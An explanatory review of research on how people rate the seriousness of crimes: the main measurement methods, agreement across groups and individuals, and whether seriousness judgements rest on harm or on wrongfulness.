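# How people judge the seriousness of crimes and moral wrongs: agreement, underlying dimensions, and use in AI systems

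## What do researchers measure when they ask how serious a crime is?

Crime seriousness is how grave people judge an offence to be. Researchers measure it by showing people the names or descriptions of offences and asking them to rate them, rank them or choose between two. *Measuring crime seriousness perceptions* (Stylianou, 2003), a literature review, dates the research from the 1960s, although the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had put nineteen crimes on a scale by 1927. Criminologists have wanted to use the results in sentencing and crime statistics. More recently, developers have begun to train AI systems on human judgements of right and wrong, collected in similar forms.

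Researchers measure people's opinions of how serious a crime is. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone measured seriousness "as judged" and allowed that his student judges might be quite wrong by some objective standard. Later researchers have also measured opinion. A high score for heroin dealing means that people regard it as grave, but the score doesn't measure whether it does more damage than a lower-scoring offence.

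### Sentencing and crime statistics

Proportionate punishment needs a ranking of crimes, a ranking of penalties, and a way to match them. Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, traces the idea to two theories of punishment. Retributivists hold that offenders should get what they deserve, so for them the seriousness of the crime determines the penalty. Deterrence theorists want penalties just heavy enough to deter people, and they also consider how common an offence is. Those who want to rehabilitate offenders have less use for a ranking of crimes, since the right treatment depends on the person. Trynes adds the practical argument that where the law differs greatly from public opinion, penalties may lose their effect and people may respect the law less.

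The US Bureau of Justice Statistics pointed out in 1985 that 100 extra pocket pickings raised the national crime rate as much as 100 extra murders. *Towards the Measurement of Criminality in Canada* (Akman, Normandeau and colleagues, 1968) describes a different problem with the Canadian crime statistics of the 1960s. When an offender committed several offences at once, the police recorded only the most serious, which they judged first by the maximum penalty. Breaking into a private home carried a possible life sentence, so a man who climbed through an open window to steal a transistor radio counted as a worse offender than one who took a million dollars from a bank vault at night.

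Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang, criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed weighting each event by its seriousness before adding it to the total. The modern field starts with their 1964 book, *The Measurement of Delinquency*. They distrusted legal labels, because a word like "robbery" covers both an armed hold-up and the theft of lunch money in a schoolyard. So they wrote short descriptions of events, stating what the offender took and how badly he hurt anyone. *The Measurement of Delinquency in Montreal* (Normandeau, 1966) reports that nearly 800 people rated 141 such offences between them. The raters were Philadelphia students and police officers, and juvenile court judges from across Pennsylvania. For the final index, Sellin and Wolfgang used 105 students' ratings of a much shorter list.

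Two of their choices affect how to interpret the results. They set out to extract "a single dimension" from what they described as the many-sided features of delinquency, so each offence got one number by design. They also limited the index to offences that injure someone or involve the theft or damage of property. They left out attempts that did no harm, because they did not count harm that might have happened, and offences between willing parties, such as drug sales. A rater could easily have scored most of the final list by adding up only injuries and dollars.

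### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is category rating, in which people answer questions such as "On a scale from 0 to 10, how serious is burglary?" It is quick and easy to understand, and a researcher can get through a long list of crimes. But the researcher has fixed the top of the scale, so a rater who has already given burglary a 7 has only three points left for everything worse. This ceiling effect compresses the differences between the offences that people most want to tell apart. Warr, in *Public Perceptions and Reactions to Violent Offending and Victimization*, reports ratings from Seattle in which murder averaged 9.66, rape 9.33 (women only), a threat with a knife, club or gun 8.25, and a burglary of one's empty home 7.20. Only about two and a half points separate the burglary from the murder. Seattle residents may really have seen the two as that close, but researchers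 can't tell from the ratings how much of the closeness reflects opinion and how much reflects the limit of the scale.

In magnitude estimation, raters score crimes relative to a standard offence, with no upper limit. They answer questions such as "If stealing a bicycle parked on the street is 10, how serious is this?" Sellin and Wolfgang borrowed the method from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who worked in psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with the stimuli that cause them. They also tried category ratings, but preferred magnitude estimation because the rater, not the experimenter, sets the range of numbers. In the Canadian version, the standard offence, scored 10, was a man taking an unlocked car and abandoning it undamaged. Raters wrote 20 for anything twice as serious and 5 for anything half as serious. They could use fractions but not zero.

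The bicycle comes from the largest study of this kind, the US National Survey of Crime Severity of 1977, in which 60,000 adults each rated 25 offences from a pool of 204. The researchers then rescaled the answers, using the theft of one dollar as the unit. Scores in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Severity of Crime* range from 0.2 for a child playing truant to 72.1 for a bomb that kills twenty people. A bomb that kills one person scores 43.9, a fatal stabbing 35.7, and breaking into a home and stealing $1,000 scores 9.6. The surveys differ too much in wording for a strict comparison, but the crimes whose ratings cluster together in the Seattle survey are spread widely here.

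The order of crimes on a seriousness scale deserves much more trust than the ratios between their scores. Officially, a score of 20 means that the public sees a crime as twice as serious as one with a score of 10, but Trynes notes that people find it difficult to judge one crime as a multiple of another. There is also evidence that people asked for a ratio judge the difference instead. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), studying judgement in general, compared six rating tasks and found that one set of underlying values could explain all six if people were subtracting one item from another, but not if they were forming ratios. The ratios also depend on how researchers average the scores. Akman and colleagues averaged the scores of 2,384 Canadian students in two ways, and a fatal assault was about 33 times as serious as a $5 theft by the geometric mean (the usual average for ratios) but 11 times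 as serious by the median. Only a minor assault and a $50 theft changed places in the order of the fourteen offences.

In paired comparison, people choose the more serious of two offences, such as perjury and receiving stolen goods, without giving either a number. Thurstone paired each of his nineteen offences with every other, making 171 pairs, and had 266 students at the University of Chicago underline the worse one in each pair, even if they had to guess.

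His way of getting from choices to distances still underlies a great deal of work on preferences. Suppose each offence has a typical position on a line of seriousness, but strikes people as somewhat worse on some occasions and somewhat milder on others, following a bell curve. A judge picks whichever of the two seems worse at that moment. If the typical positions are far apart, nearly everyone will pick the same one, and if they are close, the vote will split. One can therefore work backwards from the vote. For offences *k* and *a*, with spreads *s*<sub>k</sub> and *s*<sub>a</sub>, the relation is

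x = (k − a) / √(s<sub>k</sub>² + s<sub>a</sub>²)

where *x* is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the share of judges who chose *k*. An even vote gives 0, a 55 per cent majority about 0.13, and a 90 per cent majority about 1.28. So if 90 per cent call A worse than B, and 55 per cent call B worse than C, and the spreads are equal, the first gap is roughly ten times the second.

Thurstone computed these distances for all the pairs, combined them into one position per offence, and set zero at vagrancy, the mildest offence on the list. To check the scale, he used it to predict the students' choices. Seduction stood at 2.273 and forgery at 1.562, with spreads of 0.438 and 0.613. The formula gives 0.94, which means that 83 per cent of the students should have called seduction worse, and 82 per cent did. Some other predictions were off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points.

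The method produces a scale with an arbitrary zero, so it can't show that one crime is twice as bad as another. It also calculates the distance between crimes entirely from how much judges disagree about which is worse. If every judge thinks a $50 theft is slightly worse than a $20 theft, the formula puts them infinitely far apart. Trynes had to use a version of the calculation for incomplete data because 78 New Zealand students and soldiers were unanimous on so many pairs of crimes that the ordinary one failed.

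Thurstone acknowledged a weak point in his study. His theory describes how one person's impressions vary, but his data came from 266 students who each answered once, so he had to assume that their opinions clustered around a common middle. If the students had split into two camps over abortion, the scale would have placed it somewhere between them, where perhaps no student would have put it. His results also contain a discrepancy. In the direct comparison, 56 per cent called homicide worse than rape, but the scale, which draws on all the other comparisons, ranked rape above homicide. Thurstone thought the data might be unreliable, and with such a slim majority he may well have been right. But the same discrepancy could appear if people compared those two crimes on different grounds from those they used for the rest.

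Researchers still use paired comparisons. In *Measuring Perceptions of Crime Severity*, Shao and Crano (2026) had 227 people compare nine offences to build an up-to-date Thurstone scale. Nine offences make a manageable 36 pairs, while Sellin and Wolfgang's 141 would make 9,870.

The last method is ranking, in which people put a list of, say, ten offences in order from worst to least bad. Rankings have no maximum score at which the worst offences can bunch together, and they aren't affected by whether someone prefers large or small numbers. But they don't show how far apart the offences are. Murder, manslaughter and littering would rank first, second and third, even if someone saw a much larger gap between the last two. Ranking also forces people to be consistent, so it can't reveal contradictions that show up when people compare offences in pairs. Someone comparing pairs can say that A is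 worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A, and researchers can count such cycles as a sign of guessing or shifting standards.

### Seriousness, harmfulness and wrongfulness

Researchers using these methods don't tell people what "serious" means. The Canadian booklet instructed raters only to go by their own view and not by the law or the courts. Raters might have had at least two things in mind, harmfulness and wrongfulness. Harmfulness is the damage people believe an offence does to its victims or to society. Wrongfulness is how morally blameworthy people believe the act is, apart from that damage. Trynes similarly divides seriousness into the harm done and the offender's culpability, and regards both as the basis of retributive sentencing.

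Harm and blame often go together, but not always. In the American survey, trying to shoot someone dead and failing only because the gun misfires has a seriousness score of 16.4. Killing someone by reckless driving has a score of 19.5. The scores are close, even though the attempted shooting injures nobody and the reckless driver doesn't mean to kill anyone. Each rater combines harm and blame in some proportion, and that proportion can't be worked out from the score.

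### Three things that "people agree" can mean

When researchers report that two groups agree about the seriousness of crimes, they may mean absolute or relative agreement. In absolute agreement, the stronger kind, the groups give the same offences the same scores. In relative agreement, they only need to put the offences in the same order. Normandeau's comparison of students in Montreal and Philadelphia shows that groups can agree on the order of two offences but give them very different scores. The Philadelphia students gave a $5 theft an average score of 22.09 and a rape 186.30, while the Montreal students gave them 3.18 and 139.00. Both groups thought the rape was far worse, but the Philadelphia students rated it about 8 times as serious as the theft and the Montreal students about 44 times.

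Many studies report an intermediate case, in which two groups' scores are related by a curve but the groups differ on how many times more serious one offence is than another. Akman, Normandeau and Turner (1967), in *The Measurement of Delinquency in Canada*, separate two claims that Sellin and Wolfgang had made about any future repetition of their study. The weaker claim is that the curve Y = aX<sup>b</sup>, which becomes a straight line when one plots the logarithms, fits the relation between one group's scores and another's. The stronger claim is that *b* equals 1, so that an offence three times as serious as another for one group is also three times as serious for the other. The Montreal and Philadelphia scores supported only the weaker claim: a threefold rise in Philadelphia went with roughly a fivefold rise in Montreal. Any curve of this form with a positive *b* preserves the order of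 the offences, even when the ratios differ. A high correlation between two sets of scores is therefore good evidence of relative agreement but poor evidence of absolute agreement.

People can also agree on the grounds for their judgements, meaning that they judge offences by the same properties and give those properties similar importance. People who rank offences in the same order may still have different grounds. For example, two people might both rank a murder above a burglary and the burglary above a shoplifting, one because of what the victims lost and the other because of how callous the offender must be. Their rankings match because loss and callousness rise together across these three crimes. To distinguish the two people, a researcher needs offences on which the two standards conflict, or a different sort of question, such as how alike two crimes are, with a method of analysis that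 allows for more than one dimension.

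## How far do people agree on which offences are worse?

On average, different groups rank offences by seriousness in much the same order. This holds for black and white Americans, for men and women and, as far as researchers have looked, for residents of different countries. Individuals agree far less than the group averages suggest, and how closely they agree depends on which offences they judge.

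### Agreement between groups

The classic evidence comes from *The Seriousness of Crimes* (Rossi, Waite, Bose and Berk, 1974), in which 125 white and 75 black Baltimore residents rated offences from 1 (least serious) to 9. The study split 140 offences into two overlapping lists of 80, so most offences had only about 100 raters. The researchers concluded that a rater's background made only a moderate difference compared with the crime itself. The residents also drew fairly fine distinctions. Warr notes that they ranked the forcible rape of a stranger in a park 13th, of a neighbour 21st, and of a former spouse 62nd.

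Miethe (1984) reanalysed these data in *Types of Consensus in Public Evaluations of Crime* and found a correlation of .897 between the average ratings of white and black residents. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. Rossi and colleagues had counted anything above .70 as agreement.

Warr reports that in the National Survey of Crime Severity, which had 60,000 respondents, the order of crimes also hardly changed from one group to the next, although some scores did. Older people gave higher scores to large thefts, and victims gave higher scores than non-victims. Black respondents generally gave lower scores than white respondents, whereas in the Baltimore survey they had given higher ones. The two surveys used different scales, so the reversal may have more to do with how people use numbers than with what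 they think of crime. Either way, it is a good reason to trust the order of the offences more than the scores.

Evidence from other countries is similar but older. Graeme Newman's 1976 comparison of six cultures found "general agreement in ranks across all countries". Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007) quote this finding in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* and add that people who agree on how wrong an act is may still disagree about whether the state, the family or someone else should punish it.

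In *First Generation Immigrant Judgements of Offence Seriousness*, Los, Ignatans and Pease looked for cultural differences within one country. They used about 55,000 incidents from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which victims had scored the crime they suffered from 1 to 20. Immigrants gave higher scores than people born in Britain. Victims born in Asia stood out on property crime, giving an average of 8.77 to incidents they had reported to the police, against 6.58 among the British-born. For crimes against the person, the researchers found no reliable differences between regions of birth. But they knew the region for only 2,022 incidents involving immigrants, so they could easily have missed a real difference. The victims were also rating different events, so a group's higher scores might mean that it had suffered worse crimes.

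Police officers are a useful comparison group because they deal with crime every day and decide which complaints to pursue. In the Netherlands, Buikhuisen and Dijk (1975), in *Official Police Reporting of Criminal Offences*, found that the public rated most of 50 offences as more serious than police officers or prosecutors did. Visschers and Paoli (2025), in *A Comparison of Public and Police Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime*, surveyed 2,528 residents of Flanders and 396 police officers there, and describe the two groups' perceptions as "similar, but not identical". Both groups considered harmfulness and wrongfulness but weighted them differently.

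### From group averages to individuals

All of these comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Averaging removes most of the disagreement within each group before anyone compares the groups.

A simple model shows how large the effect is. Suppose that everyone's ratings have the same spread, set to 1, and that any two people's ratings correlate at *r*. Each person's ratings then consist of a part that everyone shares, with variance *r*, and a personal part, with variance 1 − *r*. In the average of *n* people, the shared part survives intact, but the personal parts largely cancel out and contribute only (1 − *r*)/*n*. The correlation between the averages of two such groups is therefore

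R = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The same reasoning shows that one person's ratings should correlate with the average of a large group at about the square root of *r*.

Rossi and colleagues reportedly found a mean correlation of .54 between one resident's ratings and the average of the whole sample. Squaring .54 gives an estimated correlation of about .29 between two residents' ratings. For two groups of 50 such residents, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of .95 between the groups' average ratings. Two groups can therefore agree closely on average even though their individual members agree only loosely.

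Miethe calculated both quantities directly. In his reanalysis, the average correlation between a resident and the sample mean was .567. This implies a correlation of about .32 between two residents, and he found .311, so the model fits well. Individual residents' correlations with the sample mean ranged widely, from slightly below zero to .87.

If the ratings follow bell curves, a correlation of .311 means that two randomly chosen residents would put two randomly chosen offences in the same order roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The average ratings of two groups of 50 residents would give the same order for about 90 per cent of such pairs.

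The low figure for individuals probably understates how much they agree. Someone who rates 80 offences in one sitting will give some careless answers, and might well rate some of them differently a week later. These inconsistencies count as disagreement, along with real differences of opinion. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions twice.

The formula also gives a better benchmark than .70 for judging agreement between groups. At least 37 black and 62 white Baltimore residents rated each offence. If race made no difference to the ratings, the averages for groups of that size should have correlated at about .95. The actual correlation of .897 is high but somewhat below that, which is consistent with a modest racial difference.

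Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave Thurstone's 171 pairs of offences to 260 American college students about seventy years after the original study. The new scale correlated with the old one at .51, which seems too low to support Stone's conclusion that students' ranking of crimes had not changed substantially. If the students in each period agreed with one another only as much as the residents of Baltimore did, two samples of this size with unchanged opinions should have produced a correlation of about .99. Rape and homicide were still at or near the top of the scale and vagrancy was still at the bottom, but bootlegging had fallen a long way since Prohibition, and seduction had fallen too. Opinions about crimes seem to change much more over seventy years than they differ between the groups in one city.

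### Where agreement is weakest

The sociologist Terance Miethe had already questioned the consensus in a 1982 article, arguing that researchers' methods might partly create it. Warr lists the main objections: researchers tell people that the acts are crimes, include too many violent offences, and measure agreement with unsuitable statistics. If people are told that an act is a crime, they may report what they know about the law rather than what they think of the act, and so could agree simply because they live under the same criminal code. Travis, Cullen and colleagues (1986), in *Impact of Instructions on Seriousness Ratings*, tested whether legal wording in the instructions biased the ratings and found that it was not a major factor. This weakens the first objection but doesn't rule it out, since people know that robbery is a crime however the instructions are worded.

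The objection about the choice of offences has held up better. A list that runs from murder to drunkenness will produce a high correlation as long as people agree about the two ends, even if they disagree about much of the middle. In a study of adult and juvenile offenders in institutions, the two groups' average scores correlated at .962, but when Miethe left out the assaults, the correlation fell to .59.

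He therefore looked for agreement within types of crime as well as across the whole list. Four criminal justice workers sorted the Baltimore offences into five types, and he dropped the thirty that they had put under more than one type. The last column of the table shows whether the scores of black and white residents were close enough to pass his test of absolute agreement.

| Type of offence | Correlation between black and white averages | Average correlation between two residents | Absolute agreement between black and white residents |
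|---|---|---|---|
| All 140 offences | .897 | .311 | No |
| Violent | .936 | .279 | Yes |
| Property | .667 | .254 | No |
| White-collar | .932 | .251 | Yes |
| Victimless | .933 | .339 | No |
| Public order | .837 | .292 | Yes |

Black and white residents agreed least about property crimes, differing over the order of the offences as well as the scores. Many of these crimes lie close together in the middle of the scale, where a small difference of opinion is enough to reverse the order of two of them.

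The results differed for victimless crimes, which in this study included prostitution, homosexuality and drug offences. Black and white residents ranked them in much the same order, but white residents rated them nearly a point lower on the nine-point scale. Older people rated them as more serious than younger people did. The agreement on order depended partly on two offences that nearly everyone thought grave, selling heroin and selling LSD. When Miethe removed these, the correlation between individuals' ratings and the sample mean fell from .574 to .525.

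He also calculated how much of the variation in ratings could be explained by residents' race, sex, age, education and experience of victimisation. The average was 8.8 per cent for violent crimes and 18.7 per cent for victimless ones. Chance alone would give about 8 per cent, because most offences had about 100 raters and he used eight predictors, including combinations. The figure for violent crimes is therefore little evidence that background matters, but the figure for victimless crimes is well above chance, so background does seem to affect how seriously people take them.

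A "yes" in the table is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because it means only that Miethe did not detect a difference at a strict threshold of 1 per cent. At the more usual 5 per cent, he would have detected a difference for violent crimes too. Groups also disagreed within the types. Among white-collar crimes, black residents rated offences against consumers, such as false advertising and rigged scales, as slightly more serious than white residents did, while white residents rated embezzlement and illegal interest rates as slightly more serious. Miethe suggests that people judge a crime more harshly when it could happen to them.

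### The dispute over shared intuitions of justice

Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, argue that people's intuitions about what offenders deserve are specific and widely shared across social groups and cultures, at least for what they call the core of wrongdoing: physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in transactions. They are responding to the many legal scholars who doubt that the law can give offenders what they deserve, because they think people disagree too widely about what that is.

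Their main evidence is a study in which people ranked 24 short crime scenarios by how much punishment the offender deserved. They measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*. To calculate it, one adds up the ranks that each scenario received from all the raters. If everyone gave the same ranking, these totals would be as far apart as they could be. If people ranked at random, the totals would be nearly equal. For *m* raters and *n* scenarios,

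W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. It runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, and the study found .95.

Unlike the correlations between groups, this figure is not high because of averaging. With *m* raters, the average rank correlation between two of them is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), which is .949 for 50 raters and a *W* of .95. The comparable figure for two residents of Baltimore was about .31. Jones and colleagues compare their result with other ranking tasks. *W* was also .95 for people judging the brightness of groups of spots, but .52 for readers of a travel magazine ranking eight destinations and only .095 for economists ranking the top twenty journals in their field. Jones and colleagues find it puzzling that people agree about blame as closely as they agree about brightness. They think evolution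 is the most plausible explanation, because intuitions learned from people's surroundings should vary more than these do.

*W* depends on the items being ranked as well as the people ranking them, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Anyone can rank a candle, a desk lamp and a floodlight by brightness, but people's rankings of nearly identical bulbs would give a very low *W*. The high *W* for crimes is therefore surprising only if the 24 scenarios were hard to tell apart in seriousness.

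Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, argue that the choice of scenarios produced the agreement that the study found. They quote Robinson and his co-authors, who say they built the scenarios only from principles they knew to be "deeply embedded intuitions of near unanimity". On this view, the study deliberately left out the issues that divide cultural groups, so it was unlikely to find much disagreement. Braman and colleagues accept that people everywhere may use similar mental processes to judge wrongdoing, but they think the judgements themselves vary considerably between cultural groups. On this point they agree with John Darley, a psychologist who had earlier written with Robinson in favour of basing punishment on shared intuitions.

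The critics are right that a *W* of .95 doesn't measure agreement about crime in general. Measuring that would require a fair sample of the cases that the criminal law covers. Jones and colleagues themselves quote a list from the legal scholar David Dolinko that would make a good test: an attempted home burglary, insider trading, a death caused by negligent driving, a bribe to a mine-safety inspector, possession of an ounce of cocaine, and a cross burned outside the home of a black family new to a white neighbourhood. People are unlikely to agree nearly as closely on how to rank these six.

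The study's result was still informative, because subjects could have disproved the researchers' belief that certain principles were almost universal by ranking the scenarios differently. The scenarios were also clearer than the short labels that surveys often use. *Disagreements about Justice* (2013), a chapter by Robinson, points out that when a description is ambiguous, people may disagree about what happened rather than about how blameworthy it was. Clearer descriptions probably account for some of the gap between .31 and .95, and the choice of cases for some of the rest, but only a study that varies the two separately could show how much each contributes.

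The same chapter also concedes much to the critics. It presents two studies of real disagreement and concludes that the high agreement breaks down as cases move away from the core. The two sides still differ over how much of the criminal law belongs to that core.

### Should sentences follow public rankings?

Robinson and Darley argued for following public opinion in *The Utility of Desert* (1997). They recommend giving offenders what they deserve, but on utilitarian grounds, because, like Trynes, they warn that people may lose respect for a law that conflicts with their shared intuitions. Robinson (2007), in *Intuitions of justice*, calls punishment that matches these intuitions "empirical desert", to distinguish it from the desert of moral philosophers, and says that reformers have often had reasons to depart from people's intuitions. Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010), in *The Disutility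 of Injustice*, add that retribution and crime control need not conflict.

This argument depends on agreement among the public. Miethe thinks that relative agreement is probably enough for deciding how to divide police resources, but that turning ratings into sentences requires absolute agreement. Jones and colleagues disagree. They say that a society has to choose its maximum penalty, such as death, life imprisonment or fifteen years, and that the courts then need only rank offenders correctly below it. Because there are many distinguishable cases and a limited range of penalties, each offender's rank determines his sentence.

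That last step does not follow, because agreeing on the order of offences doesn't settle how far apart their sentences should be. Suppose the maximum is 20 years for murder, and everyone ranks burglary between shoplifting and murder. A burglar could get one year or ten, and the order would be the same. Adding thousands of intermediate cases doesn't help, because a legislature could spread them evenly over the 20 years or put most of them in the first two. Groups that agree on the order can still differ greatly about the spacing, as the students in Montreal and Philadelphia did.

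One practical reason not to ask the public to set sentences is that a state would need far more prison places if prisoners served the terms people asked for. Warr describes a survey of the Pittsburgh area in which people wanted prison terms about twice as long as those inmates actually served. In a national survey, the preferred terms were two to six times as long. Public preferences were closer to the sentences judges handed down than to the time served.

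Other writers object to using opinion as the standard. In *Gauging Criminal Harm* (1991), Andrew von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg proposed ranking harms by how far an offence typically lowers the victim's standard of living, which requires evidence and argument about what crimes do to people rather than a poll. Police forces that weight crimes by harm also have to choose a basis for their weights. Los and colleagues describe one approach that uses sentencing guidelines, but they prefer victims' judgements because guidelines are so remote from what victims go through. Weights taken from guidelines also can't be used to test whether the guidelines are right.

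People can also agree and be wrong. The Baltimore residents ranked the forcible rape of a former spouse 49 places below that of a stranger. Respondents to the 1977 national survey gave a homosexual act between two willing people the same score as possessing marijuana. If a legislature had used these rankings to measure what offenders deserved, its sentences would have reflected the prejudices of the 1970s.

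Agreement about the core can matter for law reform, because laws sometimes get the easy cases wrong, as Canada's did with the stolen radio and the bank vault. Braman and colleagues think it has no consequences for reform because reformers argue about the cases outside the core, which goes a little too far. In the American survey, breaking into a bank at night and stealing $100,000 scored 15.5, and breaking into a home and stealing $100 scored 3.1. Public rankings can reveal a mistake of that size, although they don't show how many years either burglar should serve.

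## Do people judge an offence by its harm or by its wrongfulness?

The most direct way to find out why people rank offences as they do is to ask them to rate each offence on possible grounds for the ranking. Researchers have mostly asked about harmfulness and wrongfulness. They generally find that both help explain judgements of seriousness but disagree about which matters more, partly because they have analysed the ratings in different ways.

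### Warr's survey in Dallas

*What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?* (Warr, 1989) proposed the model that most later studies test. In September 1987, Warr posted questionnaires to 665 people chosen at random from the Dallas telephone directory, and 336, mostly white, sent back usable answers. They rated 31 offences for seriousness, moral wrongness and harm to the victims. The offences included robbing a store and killing two employees, breaking into a house to steal a television, and selling "large" eggs as "extra-large".

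Harm and wrongfulness rose together. Akdeniz (2020), in *What Makes a Crime Serious?*, who repeated the survey in Turkey, gives the line that best fits Warr's averages as

W = 3.50 + 0.62H

where *W* and *H* are an offence's average ratings for wrongfulness and harm, on a scale from 0 to 10. An offence that scored 4 for harm would typically score about 6 for wrongfulness, and one that scored 9 for harm would score about 9 for wrongfulness too. So people saw the gravest crimes as both very harmful and very wrong, and the two criteria came apart mainly among the milder ones.

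Respondents still distinguished harm from wrongfulness. Warr notes in his later review that they considered a crime less wrong, but no less harmful, when the offender and victim already had a relationship, such as spouses or classmates. This may be why the Baltimore residents ranked the rape of a former spouse so far below the rape of a stranger.

Warr's main proposal is that people judge a crime's seriousness by its wrongfulness if they see it as more wrong than harmful, and mainly by its harm if they see it as more harmful than wrong. In Dallas, wrongfulness was almost the only predictor of how serious people thought property crimes were, while harm was the stronger predictor for violent and life-threatening crimes. Akdeniz describes the result for violent crimes in two ways, saying once that harm was twice as strong a predictor as wrongfulness and once that wrongfulness had no detectable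 effect.

In its simplest form, the rule sets an offence's seriousness equal to its harm rating or its wrongfulness rating, whichever is higher. Suppose an offence's wrongfulness rating rises from 4 to 8. Its seriousness then rises from 4 to 8 if its harm rating is 3, but only from 7 to 8 if its harm rating is 7. If people instead added or averaged the two ratings, seriousness would rise by the same amount in both cases.

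A substantial minority of Warr's respondents saw no difference in wrongfulness between the crimes and judged seriousness by harm alone. Someone who thinks every crime is equally wrong, because it breaks the law or a commandment, can rank crimes only by the harm they do, so these respondents didn't necessarily believe that only consequences matter. Akdeniz reports that the more religious respondents in Dallas saw smaller differences in wrongfulness between crimes, and that Curry (1996) found the same among people with conservative religious beliefs.

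Taken literally, Warr's rule doesn't fit these respondents. If someone gives every crime a 10 for wrongfulness, no crime can score higher for harm, so under the rule all crimes would be equally serious. The rule may therefore describe the average ratings of offences better than it describes how each person judges them.

### Which criterion matters more?

Later studies support Warr's broader claim that people use both criteria. Rosenmerkel (2001), in *Wrongfulness and Harmfulness as Components of Seriousness of White-Collar Offenses*, had 268 American college students rate the harmfulness, wrongfulness and seriousness of eight white-collar, six property and seven violent crimes. Both harm and wrongfulness predicted seriousness, and Akdeniz reports that harm was the better predictor for white-collar crimes. On all three ratings, the students put white-collar crimes between property crimes and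 violent crimes.

Calmeiro, Sousa and Cruz studied what shapes people's ratings of harm and wrongfulness. They surveyed 408 residents of Portugal about twenty scenarios, with graver and milder versions of both conventional and white-collar crimes. Cynicism about the law affected how wrong people thought the crimes were in all four groups of scenarios, but affected how harmful they thought them only for the milder conventional crimes. This difference suggests that people didn't use "wrong" as just another word for "harmful". The survey doesn't settle whether harm or wrongfulness counts for more in judgments of seriousness.

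Most studies that compare the two find that wrongfulness explains judgements of seriousness better than harm does. *Taking wrongs seriously* (O'Connell and Whelan, 1996) surveyed a representative sample of Dubliners. Akdeniz reports that what the study called "badness" accounted for 42.3 per cent of the variation in seriousness, and "individual impact" for 10.4 per cent. In Flanders, *Public perceptions of the seriousness of crime* (Adriaenssen, Paoli and colleagues, published in print in 2020) found that wrongfulness was the better predictor overall. According to Akdeniz, harm was not the better predictor for any offence.

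Alter, Kernochan and Darley (2007), in *Transgression Wrongfulness Outweighs its Harmfulness as a Determinant of Sentence Severity*, got a similar result for punishment. They asked 116 Princeton undergraduates to rate a series of crimes for harm and wrongfulness and to suggest sentences, and the sentences depended more on wrongfulness than on harm. In a second study, 33 undergraduates did the same for violations of the university's honour code. They also read invented amendments to the code that would have based penalties on harm alone or wrongfulness alone, and they felt more contempt for the harm-only amendment. These results are about how much punishment offenders deserve, which isn't quite the same as how serious their crimes are. A person might regard a fatal accident as very serious without wanting a long sentence for the driver.

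Akdeniz found the opposite in Turkey. In 2019, 310 students at a private university in Istanbul, about two-thirds of them studying law, rated Warr's offences for seriousness, then for wrongfulness, then for harm. Akdeniz dropped a question about parking meters, which Turkey doesn't have, and converted the sums of money using the price of a Big Mac, so a $400 robbery became one of 4,000 lira. The average seriousness ratings correlated at .94 with those from Dallas three decades earlier, so the students put the crimes in nearly the same order as the Texans, but harm appeared to matter more to them.

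The table gives Akdeniz's results for the average ratings of the offences. The first two columns of numbers show how much seriousness rises with one extra point of wrongfulness or harm when the other stays the same. The last two show standardised weights, which also reflect how much the ratings of harm and wrongfulness vary between offences.

| Offences | Rise per point of wrongfulness | Rise per point of harm | Standardised weight of wrongfulness | Standardised weight of harm |
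|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 | 0.52 | .39 | .62 |
| Injury or danger to life | 0.52 | 1.07 | .34 | .85 |
| Property | 0.63 | 0.59 | .32 | .68 |

Across all the offences, an extra point on the harm rating added almost exactly as much to seriousness as an extra point on the wrongfulness rating. But harm ratings varied about 1.6 times as much from crime to crime as wrongfulness ratings, because the students thought most of the crimes fairly wrong. Harm therefore explained more of the differences in seriousness between crimes. Whether harm "matters more" depends on which of these comparisons is meant. Crimes involving injury or danger to life were the only ones for which harm clearly both added more per point and explained more of the differences.

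Even these figures are less precise than they look. They imply that average harm and average wrongfulness correlated at about .9. When two ratings are this closely correlated, it is hard to tell which one accounts for a difference in seriousness. Akdeniz's data also covered only 29 offences, with fewer in each type.

Akdeniz concludes that Warr's model holds. That is fair if the model only claims that harm and wrongfulness both matter, but the results count against the rule that seriousness follows whichever is greater. The Turkish students rated most of the offences as more wrong than harmful, so by that rule they should have judged seriousness mainly by wrongfulness. According to Akdeniz's equations, an offence that scored 4 for harm would typically score 6.3 for wrongfulness and 4.5 for seriousness, which is much closer to its harm score.

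Studies disagree partly because researchers ask different questions of the data. The Turkish results described so far concern why people rate one crime above another. Researchers also take each crime separately and ask why some people think it more serious than others do, and the answers can be very different. For killing a pedestrian while speeding, harm had a standardised weight of only .12 in this second analysis, while wrongfulness had .59. Harm probably had a low weight because almost all the students rated it at or near the maximum, so it couldn't explain why they disagreed about seriousness. They could still disagree about how much to blame the driver.

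The same ceiling affects another of Akdeniz's findings, that students agreed far more closely about the crimes they considered grave. The correlation between a crime's average seriousness and the variation in its ratings was −.77. Some of this is inevitable on a scale that stops at 10, because if the average is 9.5, few people can have given an answer far from it.

When researchers compare people's ratings of one crime at a time, wrongfulness tends to predict seriousness well. In Dallas, harm was the stronger predictor for only five crimes, with three ties. In Istanbul, it was stronger for about half. The Flemish finding that harm was not the stronger predictor for any offence probably comes from the same kind of comparison. If so, it is good evidence that when people in Flanders disagree about a crime's seriousness, they usually also disagree about its wrongfulness, but much weaker evidence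 that harm has little to do with why they rank murder above theft.

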